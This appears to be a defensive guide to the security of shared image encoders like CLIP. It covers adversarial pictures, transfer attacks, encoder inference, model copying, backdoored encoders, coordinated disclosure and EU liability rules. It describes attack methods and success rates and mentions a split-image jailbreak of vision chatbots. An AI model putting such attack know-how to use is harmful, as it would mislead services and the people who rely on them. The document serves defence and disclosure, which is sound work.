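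Using several encoders helped even without training on altered pictures. In a test on animal photographs, a single encoder classified 35% of the altered pictures correctly, three ordinary encoders together 59%, and the full defence 75%. The improvement required about 30% more computing time per picture and more than twice the memory.

ZePAD becomes less effective as alterations grow. For five of the encoders on everyday objects, average accuracy under attack fell from 79% at ε = 10/255 to 58% at 16/255. Its designers consider it extremely difficult for an attacker to work out which two public encoders a service uses. Encoder inference makes that assumption less safe, although Fu and colleagues did not test their method on services that combine encoders. The attackers in the main tests did not have the deployer's fine-tuned encoders, so the results give little evidence of how well ZePAD would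 work if those leaked.

### Defences that share a weakness

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to clean each picture before encoding it. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Meta's DINOv2. Dithering reduces each colour to a few levels and passes the rounding errors on to neighbouring pixels. With the three levels 0, 127.5 and 255, a value of 100 becomes 127.5, and the neighbours share the error of −27.5. Dithering disrupts the fine pattern of an alteration while keeping the average colour of each area. A light blur then removes most of the speckle.

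An attack designed to survive image processing, at ε = 3/255, cut accuracy from 94.9% to 0.4% when there was no defence. Dithering and blurring the pictures kept accuracy under attack at 79.6%, but reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures to 90.8%. Blurring alone caused the same four-point drop on unaltered pictures and kept accuracy under attack at 69.7%. JPEG compression barely affected accuracy on unaltered pictures, but accuracy under attack was only 2.8%. Belousov and colleagues also tested attackers who allowed for the dithering, and report that the defence still worked.

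*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) gives reason for caution about all such cleaning. It tested eight cleaning methods in front of the same classifier, including blurring, JPEG compression and several methods that use an image-generating model to remove alterations. The attacker did not know which method the service used, so they sent alterations computed to survive a ninth, public method. With ε = 4/255, these succeeded against the eight defences in 58% to 96% of cases, with an average of 79.5%. The published average of 80.4% also includes the classifier with no defence. An attack that ignored the cleaning succeeded in only 16.5% of cases on average.

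Wang and colleagues explain that every cleaning method has to preserve the parts of a picture that matter for recognition, so all of them leave similar places where an alteration can survive. Keeping the method secret, or switching between methods at random, therefore adds little protection. Their attacker had an exact copy of the classifier behind the cleaning step, and someone who knows only the public encoder would probably succeed less often. Wang and colleagues did not test dithering.

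Robust encoders also share weaknesses, but so far with less effect. Images computed on one robust version of CLIP misled LLaVA chatbots built on another in 6% to 12% of cases, compared with 13% to 14% for direct attacks on those encoders. Attacks transferred between FARE and Sim-CLIP, which like FARE stays close to CLIP's embeddings, succeeded almost as often as direct attacks. They succeeded about half as often when one of the two encoders was TeCoA, a third robust version. This matters for ZePAD because its two public encoders undergo similar training against attacks. The encoders were originally trained with different methods, which may make them less likely to share weaknesses, but Wang and colleagues did not test that combination.

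Adding random noise to each picture has given mixed results as a defence. Malik and colleagues found that it greatly improved how a chatbot with ordinary CLIP performed under attack, even when the attacker allowed for noise in general. They do not claim that it stops an attacker who adapts fully to the defence. Zhou and colleagues' earlier tests of noise on small encoders were less encouraging. A deployer should test any cleaning step on its own service, using an attack that takes the step into account.

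### Limiting answers and queries

Returning only the name of the dish, without probabilities, makes the private model harder to copy, but the effect varied by task, from 2 to 29 points of accuracy in Fu and colleagues' tests. Withholding probabilities doesn't protect against encoder inference, which needs only the top answer, or against altered pictures that an attacker prepares offline. If customers need to know how certain an answer is, the service can return a coarse rating such as "likely" or "uncertain", which reveals less than exact probabilities.

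An attacker limited to 200 queries a day would need 250 days to send the 50,000 queries used in the copying experiment, but only two days to send the 310 used in the identification experiment. An attacker who can open many accounts can get around the limit, so the deployer should also watch for groups of new accounts that send similar pictures.

A filter for unnatural pictures could catch the noise images used for identification, but it has to examine the pixels or use another encoder. Those images have nearly the same embeddings as real photographs, so a filter that receives only f(x) will treat them as photographs.

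Slightly altered photographs are harder to detect. ZePAD can flag a picture when its robust classifiers are much more confident than its ordinary classifier. This method was 64% to 83% accurate, depending on the task. If the 83% accurate detector misjudged 17% of unaltered pictures, it would wrongly flag 17,000 of every 100,000 unaltered uploads. A deployer could use this signal to choose cases for a second check, but not to reject customers automatically.

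### Protecting stored embeddings and the loading process

Stored embeddings need the same protection as the text or photographs they came from. Encrypting the database protects the data on a stolen disk or backup, as long as the key is stored elsewhere. It does not stop an intruder who takes over the search server, because that server must normally decrypt the embeddings to compare them. The deployer should limit which programs and employees can read the database, and never send embeddings to customers. When a user deletes a photograph, the service should also delete the embedding and any cached copies. Deleting embeddings that the service no longer needs is the simplest protection.

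Isolation limits what a malicious download can do. The deployer can fetch the files on one machine, then load them in a separate environment that has no network connection, passwords or customer data. If the encoder passes the acceptance checks, the deployer saves its weights in a weights-only format and copies only that file to production. The fake Privacy Filter's script would have failed there because it had to fetch its harmful command from another website. Isolation takes some setup time and slows updates. It fails if the code can break out of the environment, and it cannot reveal a backdoor in the weights.

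### A second model for consequential decisions

When a wrong answer could cause serious harm, the deployer can run a second model and send disagreements to a person. The two models must answer separately. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) tested feeding a robust encoder and ordinary CLIP into the same language model. On one benchmark, the combination scored 76.3 on unaltered pictures, compared with 68.0 for the robust encoder alone. Under attack at ε = 2/255, it scored 35.1, compared with 59.9, making it about as vulnerable as a system using ordinary CLIP alone.

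An ordinary encoder and a robust one make a better pair than two robust versions of CLIP. Wang and colleagues found that images altered to fool ordinary CLIP misled chatbots with robust encoders in at most 0.6% of cases, and that images altered to fool robust encoders misled chatbots with ordinary CLIP in at most 2.4%. These tests used ε = 4/255. In Mei and colleagues' tests, which used larger alterations, images altered to fool FARE did mislead another chatbot. An attacker who has both encoders could also compute one alteration against both, which Wang and colleagues did not try.

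To guard against backdoors, the second encoder should also come from a different publisher and be trained on different data. A robust version of CLIP, for example, may inherit a backdoor from CLIP.

The main cost is people's time. Suppose each model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in

2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

of cases, so a service with 2,000 cases a day will send 190 to a person. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, there will be fewer disagreements to review, but the second model will also catch fewer errors.

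### Replacing the encoder

A deployer may have to abandon an encoder at short notice, for example after someone finds a backdoor in it. The deployer will then need to retrain the private classifier and reset any thresholds based on its scores. If the service stores embeddings for search, the deployer must also recompute all of them.

Each encoder arranges its embeddings in its own way. Two encoders may both produce 768 numbers, but the 17th number from one has no fixed relation to the 17th from the other. If the service encodes a new photograph with the new encoder and compares the result with embeddings from the old one, the distances are meaningless. FARE is a partial exception because its training keeps its embeddings near CLIP's, but mixing the two in one database could still distort the rankings.

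Suppose the diet app stores embeddings for 10 million photographs, each photograph takes up 0.5 megabytes, and one rented graphics processor can read and encode 200 photographs a second at $2 an hour. The new embeddings will take up

10,000,000 × 768 × 4 bytes = 30.7 gigabytes,

and the processor will need

10,000,000 / 200 = 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours,

at a cost of about $28. Moving the 5 terabytes of photographs out of another company's cloud at $0.09 per gigabyte would add $450. With a paid encoder at $0.0001 per picture, the encoding itself would cost $1,000 instead of $28. All of these sums are probably smaller than the wages of the engineers who plan and test the change.

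The deployer can recompute the embeddings only if it still has the photographs. A company that deleted the photographs for privacy would have to translate the old embeddings. Malik and colleagues trained linear maps from robust encoders' embeddings to CLIP's, which worked much better for some encoders than others. Translation also cannot restore details the old encoder discarded, or correct an embedding that came from an altered picture.

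While changing encoders, the service can keep using the old database as it fills a new one, and encode new uploads with both encoders. Once the new system passes its tests, the service switches all searches at once. The deployer should rehearse this with a spare encoder before any emergency. A rehearsal may reveal that nobody kept the labelled pictures needed to retrain the classifier. Normally the old version remains available in case the new one fails, but if the old encoder was replaced because of a backdoor, it is safer to switch off the affected feature.

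### What two deployers should change first

The diet app is run by a small company. Misidentifying a dish does little harm, and an attacker has little reason to cause such an error. Malicious code on the company's computers or a leak of users' photographs would do the company more harm, so it should address those risks first.

| Priority | Change | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Download a pinned version from the publisher's own account and load it in isolation, in a weights-only format | Malicious code could reach passwords and customer data | Ordinary practice |
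| 2 | Protect and delete embeddings together with the photographs | Anyone with CLIP could search leaked embeddings for sensitive content | Ordinary practice; experiments on text show that embeddings can leak their contents |
| 3 | Keep the labelled pictures and a tested script for changing encoders | The computing cost is small, but missing data could make a change impossible | Ordinary practice |
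| 4 | Return only the dish's name | It makes copying harder at almost no cost | Experiments |
| 5 | Limit daily queries per customer | Copying takes far more queries than normal use | Ordinary practice; experiments supply the query counts |
| 6 | Do without a robust encoder or second model for now | Both have costs, and altered pictures are a minor threat here | Judgement, using the costs measured in experiments |

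The hospital supplier sells software that looks for tumours in images of tissue samples. A patient could die if the software misses a tumour, and the labelled images are expensive to replace. The supplier should take the same care with downloads, but it also has reason to pay for protection against wrong answers.

| Priority | Change | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the acceptance checks, load the encoder in isolation and scan it for backdoors before and after fine-tuning | A tampered encoder could affect every hospital that uses the product | Ordinary practice; experiments show that scans miss some backdoors |
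| 2 | Accept images only from authenticated hospital equipment and staff | An attacker must control the digital image to alter it | Ordinary practice |
| 3 | Compare a frozen robust encoder with a fully fine-tuned one on ordinary, edited and attacked tissue images | Robust training can cost a lot of accuracy on specialised images, and fine-tuning protects unevenly | Experiments, mostly on other kinds of images |
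| 4 | Run a separate second model of different origin and send disagreements to a pathologist | One altered image or backdoor is less likely to mislead both | Experiments on chatbots; not tested on tissue images |
| 5 | Give embeddings the same protection as patient records | They may reveal medical information | Ordinary practice; experiments on text show the risk |
| 6 | Rehearse a change of encoder, including the medical accuracy tests | Hospitals may depend on the product when a flaw appears | Ordinary practice |
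| 7 | Replace exact probabilities with a few levels of certainty, and limit queries | Copying is most worthwhile where labels are expensive, but doctors still need to know how certain an answer is | Experiments for withholding scores; ordinary practice for limits |

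## Reporting a flaw in an encoder that many services share

Even a deployer that has rehearsed changing its encoder needs someone to tell it when the change is necessary. That person is often an outside researcher, who must decide whom to contact, how much to reveal and when to publish. Ordinary software has an established procedure for this, called coordinated disclosure, but it depends on conditions that a shared encoder often doesn't meet.

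### How coordinated disclosure normally works

Two international standards cover the vendor's part. ISO/IEC 29147 deals with receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 with the investigation and repair in between. Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017), in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, give advice to everyone involved, including the researcher. They wrote it at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between researchers and vendors. In outline, the procedure has five steps:

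1. The researcher privately sends the vendor a description of the flaw and a way to reproduce it.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The vendor prepares a fix and agrees on a publication date with the researcher.
4. The vendor releases the fix with an advisory, and the researcher publishes the details.
5. Customers install the fix.

Researchers usually set a deadline, because otherwise a vendor could postpone the fix indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. If they release a fix in that time, customers get another 30 days to install it. CERT/CC's default is 45 days. These deadlines are the organisations' own policies, not requirements of the ISO standards.

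The Diffusers flaws followed this pattern, and Zaban and Shani held back their full analysis until well after the fix. The delay was worthwhile because one organisation could write the fix and users could install it without rebuilding their products.

### Why the procedure fits an encoder badly

A publisher cannot recall an encoder once others have downloaded it. If OpenAI withdrew CLIP, the copies on deployers' servers and the chatbots that contain it would keep running, and mirrors and quantised versions would remain available. Even removing an openly malicious file can leave copies behind. One of Düzgün's five models stayed available on Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled it.

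The publisher also doesn't know who the deployers are. Hugging Face sees the requests for a file, but many come from automated systems with no user logged in. A publisher can require users to log in and share their contact details before downloading from a repository, which Hugging Face calls gating. This gives the publisher a mailing list for warnings, but it puts some users off and misses everyone who gets the file elsewhere.

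Even with a complete list, the publisher could not warn every deployer in secret. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak among 100 recipients would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

Makers of open-source software libraries also cannot recall old copies and do not know most of their users. But a corrected library normally works in place of the old one, whereas installing a corrected encoder usually takes as much work as switching to a different encoder.

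A 90-day disclosure embargo is least suited to a weakness in clean weights. An embargo gives a vendor time to prepare a fix, so it achieves much less if no fix is likely within that time. CLIP's sensitivity to small alterations, for example, came from ordinary training, and nobody can remove it by correcting a few lines of code.

### Whom to tell, and what counts as a fix

Who should receive the report depends on where the flaw is. The table distinguishes three cases: flaws in the code that loads an encoder, tampering with its weights or training data, and weaknesses in an encoder trained without tampering.

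| Flaw | Whom to tell first | What counts as a fix | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader code | The library's maintainers | A corrected version of the library | Yes |
| Tampered weights or poisoned training data | The hub, and the publisher unless it is a suspect | Withdrawing the file and moving services to clean weights | Plausible for a genuine release, unlikely for a fake one |
| Inherent weakness of clean weights | The publisher, and any deployer whose service the researcher has shown to be affected | None for the released file; other encoders and protections in the service can reduce the risk | A poor fit for the encoder, but possible for a particular product |

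A researcher who finds tampered weights may not know who tampered with them. A dishonest publisher who is warned first could delete the repository and its history. The hub can preserve the files and account records before it blocks downloads, so the researcher should notify the hub first if they suspect the publisher.

An honest publisher needs to know where the backdoor came from. One OpenCLIP model learned an unintentional backdoor from the CC3M dataset, and retraining on the same pictures could have recreated it. The dataset's maintainers and other publishers who trained on it therefore need the report too.

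Repairing a backdoored encoder is less reliable than replacing it. Jin and colleagues found that a backdoor can return with later training, so a publisher who releases a repaired encoder should report tests run both before and after fine-tuning.

When a weakness is inherent, the publisher can still describe it on the model card, publish the results of attacks at stated limits, and recommend a more robust encoder if one exists. These steps protect a service only after its deployer reads the warning and acts on it.

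### When a flaw gets a CVE number

A CVE number is a shared name for a flaw. If a deployer's bill of materials lists Diffusers 0.37, a scanner can match that version to the three CVE numbers and alert the deployer. For this to work with an encoder, the catalogue entry and the bill of materials would have to identify the same file, preferably by its hash.

The CVE programme authorises several hundred organisations, many of them software vendors, to assign CVE numbers. Its assignment rules, revised in 2024, have no separate category for model weights, so the general test applies, which requires a product to have a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A flaw can receive a number even if no fix exists, and the catalogue contains many entries for products that their makers no longer support.

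Loader flaws clearly pass this test, but it is less clear whether tampered weights do. The closest software precedent is XZ Utils, a compression tool in many Linux systems. In 2024, a developer discovered that somebody had hidden a backdoor in two official releases, and the backdoor was assigned CVE-2024-3094. Users could check the CVE record to see which versions of a legitimate product to remove. A backdoor in a genuine release of a popular encoder would be a similar case.

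The fake Privacy Filter was malicious from the start, so there was no legitimate product to correct. The CVE catalogue generally excludes such software. OpenSSF keeps a public list of malicious software packages with its own identifiers. A similar list for models would help deployers check files they downloaded before the hub removed them.

Inherent weaknesses are the hardest to catalogue. In March 2020, CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#425163 about inputs altered to mislead classifiers trained by gradient descent, which include nearly every modern image classifier. The note is accurate, but a deployer cannot use it to decide which encoder to replace. A CVE number for CLIP's sensitivity to altered pictures would be similarly unhelpful. Scanners would flag every product containing CLIP for as long as the product existed, even if its developers had taken every reasonable precaution.

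A CVE number is more useful when it refers to a decision that one vendor can reverse. CVE-2019-20634 concerns an email filter from the security company Proofpoint, which put its classifier's scores in the headers of messages. Outsiders could collect these scores and use them to train a copy of the classifier. No patch can prevent model copying in general, but a vendor can stop publishing the scores. The equivalent for the diet app would be a report that it reveals exact probabilities, which let a customer solve for h. Since the app runs on the deployer's own servers, customers would have no fix to install, and a direct report to the deployer would achieve more than a catalogue entry.

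### What researchers have done

Published studies of encoder flaws have handled disclosure in different ways. Fu and colleagues identified six encoders from OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face behind image classifiers, and released the code for encoder inference with their paper. The paper has no disclosure statement and doesn't mention notifying the three organisations, though the researchers may have done so.

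Fu and colleagues had not attacked a live commercial service, so they had no victim to warn. But one of their demonstrations could clearly cause harm. After identifying LLaVA's encoder, they computed pictures that looked like harmless mosaics but had nearly the same embeddings as images of text containing false medical claims. LLaVA then described the pictures as containing those claims. Companies that offered LLaVA-1.5 to the public would have had good reason to know this, but the researchers had no list of those companies.

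If notified, OpenAI might have added a warning to the model card, but it would not have issued a patch, since the attack used CLIP exactly as released. Fu and colleagues also had no reliable remedy to offer deployers, since JPEG compression had proved easy to bypass.

The EEG study raises the same difficulty. Cong and colleagues describe "a shared upstream security risk" that affects separately built systems. They promise to publish their code but do not report notifying anyone. A warning matters even more here because the attack needs no queries and a deployer would struggle to discover the attacker's preparation on its own.

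Liu and Wu, two of the three researchers who wrote the EEG study, had also helped create MIRepNet, the one of the four encoders whose private models lost the most accuracy. They could add a warning to MIRepNet's documentation without waiting for a reply. The other three encoders came from other groups, which could add warnings only if they heard about the results.

Jin and colleagues published the code that makes their backdoored encoders but withheld the encoders themselves. Withholding the files prevents a deployer from downloading one by accident, or an attacker from uploading one under another name. It does little to stop a capable attacker, who can run the complete attack in 30 minutes to six hours on a single graphics processor. Developers of scanners can also use the code to make the backdoored encoders they need for testing.

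Rashid and Dasu (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks*, came closest to the ordinary procedure. They found a way around the safety training of chatbots that accept images and reported it to OpenAI and Google through the companies' official channels. They offered the technical details, their results and a proposed defence under an embargo of about 90 days, which would end when the conference proceedings were published, and were willing to change the dates if the companies asked. When they last revised their statement, neither company had replied.

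Rashid and Dasu withheld their attack code and intend to keep doing so after the embargo. However, their preprint is public, and they say it describes the method in enough detail for qualified researchers to rebuild the attack. Skilled attackers could do the same, so the embargo could not keep the method secret. Withholding the code still makes the attack harder for everyone else to reproduce.

They notified OpenAI and Google, the makers of the two closed commercial models they had tested. The statement mentions no notice to makers of open models or to companies that build on them. This is understandable, because OpenAI and Google each control one service and have an address for reports, while an open model has an unknown number of deployers. But as a result, the parties with the fewest resources may learn of a flaw last.

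### What AI vendors' policies cover

Reporting a flaw privately requires a channel for reports, which many AI vendors lack. In *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, a study for the USENIX Security conference, Piao, Li and Woods (2026) looked for disclosure policies at 264 AI vendors and found them at 168 (about 64%). Only 18% of the vendors explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities.

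The vendors in this study fall into three groups. Some state that AI vulnerabilities are in scope and welcome reports of them. Others have a policy for ordinary security flaws that does not mention AI, so a researcher cannot tell whether it covers a flaw in an encoder. The rest exclude AI vulnerabilities or have no reporting channel.

Scope also varies with the type of flaw. Vendors generally accept reports about data access, authorisation and model extraction (copying a private model through its answers). They often exclude jailbreaks, which get around a model's safety training, and hallucinations, which are false statements a model produces without an attacker. The phrase in the study's title suggests one reason, which is that a vendor may regard some abuse as a consequence of what the product does, not as a defect. A deployer could make the same argument about altered pictures, since any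 image classifier can be misled to some extent. A researcher should therefore report a concrete effect, such as "this picture makes your insurance app approve a false claim", instead of reporting that CLIP is sensitive to alterations in general.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 359 research papers and 1,130 entries from a database of AI incidents. The policies and papers focused more on technical flaws in isolation, while most incidents concerned harmful content. The incident figures are weak evidence that encoder flaws matter little in practice, because some harms are more likely to be recorded than others. A harmful chatbot reply is easy to screenshot and share, but a successful attack on an image classifier looks like an ordinary mistake, so few people would think to record it as an incident.

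When a flaw affects many companies, some of them probably have no channel for reporting it. At the 64% rate, the chance that ten of these vendors picked at random would all have one is about 0.64¹⁰, or 1%. Deployers such as the maker of the diet app may be even less prepared, because they may not think of themselves as AI vendors.

A small deployer can set up a reporting channel in an afternoon by putting a contact address in a file called security.txt, which researchers know to look for on a company's website. The accompanying policy should name backdoored encoders, altered inputs, model copying and leaked embeddings, and promise an acknowledgement within a few days. It should also set limits on testing, such as using only the researcher's own account and stopping as soon as somebody else's data appears.

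### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher can study CLIP on a private computer, but showing that the flaw affects the diet app requires sending the app altered pictures, which may break its terms of use. The company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. A cautious researcher might then publish only the laboratory results and leave the affected companies to work out how exposed they are.

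Many disclosure policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. A deployer can make this promise only for itself. If its app runs on another provider's cloud or uses a rented encoder, the researcher may also need permission from that provider.

The US Department of Justice also offers some protection. In 2022, it told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal computer-crime law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent companies from suing or bind prosecutors in other countries. It covers security research, so it is less clear whether it applies to tests for problems such as biased or false answers.

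In March 2025, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a system designed for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It has three main parts:

- Researchers would file reports in a standard form and follow shared rules for testing in good faith.
- AI providers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, beyond conventional security, and promise legal protection to those who follow the rules.
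- New infrastructure would pass each report to all the organisations it might concern, because a flaw in one model often carries over to others.

The standard form would help with encoders if it included the file's hash, the version of the loading library and the test conditions. A deployer could then search for the hash immediately. A broad scope would make clear whether reports about altered pictures are welcome.

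The shared infrastructure addresses the hardest problem, which is that an individual researcher cannot find every service built on CLIP. A coordinator could keep a register in which deployers privately list the encoders they use, and alert only those affected. But an attacker who stole the register would learn which encoder each service uses without needing encoder inference. The arithmetic on leaks also suggests that early alerts sent to hundreds of companies would not stay secret for long. A coordinator may do better to use the register for fast public warnings than for long private embargoes.

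### Publishing when no fix exists

Rashid and Dasu decided to publish because the weakness was already present in deployed systems and silence would delay work on defences. Their argument is reasonable, but it applies to almost every unfixed flaw, including those where waiting a month would clearly help. The decision should also depend on how much publication would help attackers and how much deployers could do with the information.

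A simple calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Let a be the monthly number of successful attacks if the flaw stays private, b the number after publication if no deployer reacts, and m the share of those attacks that deployers' precautions would then prevent. Publication reduces the harm if

b(1 − m) < a, or b / a < 1 / (1 − m).

If a software patch stops the attack completely and 80% of users install it, m is 0.8, and publication reduces the harm as long as attacks increase less than fivefold. For a weakness in clean weights, perhaps half of the deployers react, and their precautions stop half of the attacks. Then m is 0.25, and publication does harm in the short run if attacks increase by more than a third.

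The case for publication is stronger in the longer run, because the private figure a will rise as other people find the same flaw, and published work attracts researchers who may find a defence. Other people were quite likely to discover encoder inference independently, since the earlier watermarking method that Fu and colleagues mention relies on the same main idea. If it had stayed secret for years, deployers would have kept believing that they could hide an encoder by not naming it.

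A researcher can also publish some details and withhold others. For an inherent weakness, deployers need to know which encoders are affected, under what conditions, how large the effect is and which precautions reduce it. Withholding the finished attack program and working attack images, which deployers do not need, reduces b and barely changes m. Trusted researchers can still request the code to check the results.

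If a researcher has shown that the weakness affects a particular live service, the company running it should get time to react, even when the encoder has no fix. The company may be able to restrict who can upload pictures, add a human check or switch off a feature. In the meantime, the researcher can publish the general finding without naming the company.

A backdoor in a popular encoder calls for a different order of disclosure. Deployers can protect themselves at once by switching to clean weights, but only if they know which file is affected. The first announcement can therefore give a warning and the file's hash, so that deployers can check their copies, but leave out the trigger, which would show others how to use the backdoor.

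This does not keep the trigger secret for long, because attackers who know which encoder to examine may be able to reconstruct it with a scanner such as CLIP-Inspector. Fine-tuned and quantised copies also have different hashes from the original, so their users need a lineage test or a good bill of materials to discover that the warning applies to them. A few days of private notice to the hub and the largest known deployers is probably sensible in such a case. Ninety days would leave everyone else running a compromised encoder while more people learned of the flaw.

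### What a deployer does with a report

Suppose the diet app uses Foodlab's fine-tuned version of CLIP. On a Monday morning, a researcher reports that a small printed pattern makes the app label any dish a salad. The message includes 20 sample pictures and the hash of Foodlab's file. The table gives a realistic schedule for a small company, unless the law sets a shorter deadline.

| Time | Action | Result in this example |
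|---|---|---|
| Monday | Acknowledge the report and find the affected products | The app and an internal photo-tagging tool both use the encoder |
| Tuesday | Reproduce the flaw in isolation | The pattern works on nearly every picture |
| Tuesday afternoon | Limit the harm | The company switches off automatic dish names |
| Wednesday | Inform Foodlab and the hub | The hub preserves the files and blocks new downloads |
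| Thursday | Tell customers | Users learn what happened and which entries to check |
| Second week | Move to a clean encoder and test the service again | Automatic dish names return |
| Within about a month | Publish an account with the researcher | Other deployers learn how to check their own services |

To find the affected products, the deployer searches its bill of materials for the compromised file's hash and for anything derived from Foodlab's encoder, such as a quantised copy in the phone app. It also checks caches, backups and test servers, because somebody may later restore the file from them. The sample pictures could contain malicious code, so the deployer opens them only on an isolated machine.

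To reproduce the flaw, the deployer uses 200 of its own pictures, none of which shows a salad, because the researcher's samples may be unrepresentative. The app labels 3 of the unaltered pictures as salads, 4 when a different pattern of the same size is added, and 188 when the reported pattern is added. This rules out the innocent explanation that any sticker on a plate confuses the app. The deployer then runs the 200 patterned pictures through the original CLIP with a newly trained classifier. If the effect disappears, the problem came from Foodlab's version, not from CLIP or the deployer's own training pictures.

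To limit the harm, the deployer can switch off the affected feature, which is quicker than replacing the encoder. Users of a diet app, for example, can type the names of dishes for a week. Blocking the reported pattern would be a weaker alternative, because an attacker might alter it slightly or know of another trigger. The deployer keeps a copy of the compromised encoder and the logs for the investigation, but stores them where no product can load them.

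Stored embeddings can help show whether anyone used the backdoor. In attacks like BadEncoder, pictures with the trigger get nearly the same embedding as the attacker's reference photograph. The deployer can average the embeddings of its test pictures that contain the trigger and search the database for close matches. If the search finds 40 matches, and 37 of them show real salads, only three need further investigation. The search would miss uploads whose embeddings the deployer has deleted, and it may fail for backdoors that work in another way.

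**Informing the publisher and the hub.** Other deployers remain exposed until Foodlab and the hub act, so the company should not wait for its own repair before reporting the flaw. It sends Foodlab and the hub the file's hash, the test results and the download date. It also asks the researcher whether they have already contacted either one, since two separate reports can cause confusion about who may publish what. If Foodlab seems to have planted the backdoor, the hub should get the report first. If nobody answers, CERT/CC or a national computer-security agency can help.

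The company should tell customers in plain language which feature gave unreliable answers, when it did so, and what they should do. It should distinguish what it knows from what it is still checking. It should say "We have found no sign that anyone used the flaw" only if it has looked, and should add how far back its records go. The notice does not need to include the trigger.

The order would change for the company that sells tumour-detection software to hospitals. It should warn the hospitals as soon as it has reproduced the flaw, or earlier if the report is credible, because pathologists can examine every sample themselves until the software is safe. A two-day delay could lead to a missed tumour, which is worse than the extra work a false alarm would create.

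A report about a weakness in clean weights starts with the same steps, but there is no equivalent of the second week's repair. Suppose a researcher shows that alterations computed on the original CLIP mislead the diet app in 60% of cases. Reinstalling CLIP would not help. The deployer has to measure the attack's success rate on its own service, try the available protections and measure again. If the rate falls to 25%, the deployer has reduced the problem but not fixed it, and should give the researcher both figures. Customers need a notice only if the remaining errors could affect them, as they probably could if the customer is a hospital or an insurer.

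When the flaw is in the loading library, the deployer can often install the corrected version on the first day. Finding out whether an attacker has already exploited the flaw through a malicious repository is the larger task. The deployer checks which models each machine loaded while the old version was installed and looks for Python files that nobody approved. If any of those files ran, the deployer replaces every password and access key that the machine could read, because an attacker who copied them could still use them after the library is updated.

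## Who is answerable when a commercial service reuses a free model

Removing Foodlab's encoder from the diet app protects future users, but someone may already have been hurt. Suppose the app costs €5 a month and warns users about allergens. A woman with a peanut allergy photographs a satay dish in a takeaway box that happens to have the pattern printed on it. The backdoor makes the app label the dish a salad, so she gets no warning, eats it and spends three days in hospital. Foodlab gave the encoder away under the MIT licence, a permissive licence that disclaims all liability.

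Under EU law, the company that sells the app has to check the encoder, report certain attacks and pay for the injury. Foodlab has little or no legal responsibility unless it makes money from the encoder. The app's seller is the "manufacturer" under the security and liability laws and the "provider" under the AI Act, which reserves "deployer" for organisations, such as hospitals, that use a finished system.

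### Who must check the encoder

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the EU market. From 11 December 2027, when most of it starts to apply, a manufacturer must exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free ones, so that they do not compromise the security of its product.

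The Act's preamble suggests four checks, of which a manufacturer should consider one or more:

- whether the component has a CE marking, which indicates that its maker claims to meet the Act's requirements;
- whether it gets regular security updates;
- whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it;
- whether it passes additional security tests.

The first three checks suit ordinary software better than encoders. A free encoder normally has no CE marking, most publishers never update the weights, and vulnerability databases rarely list flaws in weights. In practice, due diligence on an encoder therefore mostly means testing it. A company could search a database for Foodlab's encoder, find nothing and claim to have done its duty. That claim would be hard to defend for an allergen warning, because the Act calls for more care where a component poses more risk.

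Whether the Act applies depends on how customers get the service. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission published on 27 July 2026, explains that the Act applies only if users receive software to run on their own side. It usually doesn't cover software that runs only on the company's servers. The diet app is covered because people install it on their phones. The server that runs the encoder is covered too, because the company developed that service and the app cannot recognise dishes without it. If the company offered the recogniser only through a website, the Act would not cover it. The EU's NIS2 directive on network security might apply instead, but generally only to cloud providers of at least medium size.

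The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) predicts that the authorities that enforce the Act will follow it. The Act exempts medical devices because they have their own EU security rules, so the hospital supplier's obligations come from those rules instead.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, Foodlab's duties depend on whether it earns money from the encoder, because the Act treats a free open-source component as on the market only if its original maker monetises it. According to Orrick, a company that sells one version and gives away another is an "open-source software steward" for the free version, with lighter duties. The hub has no duties merely for hosting the file.

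These exceptions are hard to apply to encoders. The Act defines free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass it on. Foodlab published its weights but not its food pictures, and it is unclear from the definition whether weights alone are enough. Requiring users to register before downloading, so that the publisher can warn them about flaws, creates a further problem because the guidance excludes software whose source code is shared only on a restricted or conditional basis. Demanding personal data can also make a free release commercial, unless the publisher uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. A contact list kept only for security warnings may pass that test, but one also used for marketing would not.

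### Who must report an attack

The duty to report attacks started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also covers products that were already on sale. A manufacturer must notify the responsible national security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when it learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product.

Suppose the app's maker learns at noon on Tuesday that a prankster has been putting stickers with the pattern on takeaway boxes. The company must send an early warning by noon on Wednesday and a fuller notification by noon on Friday. If the clean encoder goes live on the 15th, the final report is due by the 29th. These deadlines apply even if the company does not yet know how the backdoor got into Foodlab's file.

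A researcher's private report does not trigger these deadlines, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. The pattern on the woman's box got there by accident, so her case probably does not count as exploitation either. It might still be a severe incident, which has the same first two deadlines, if it damaged the integrity of an important function. The Act was written with conventional intrusions in mind, so a company unsure whether a mislabelled dish qualifies would be wise to ask the authority.

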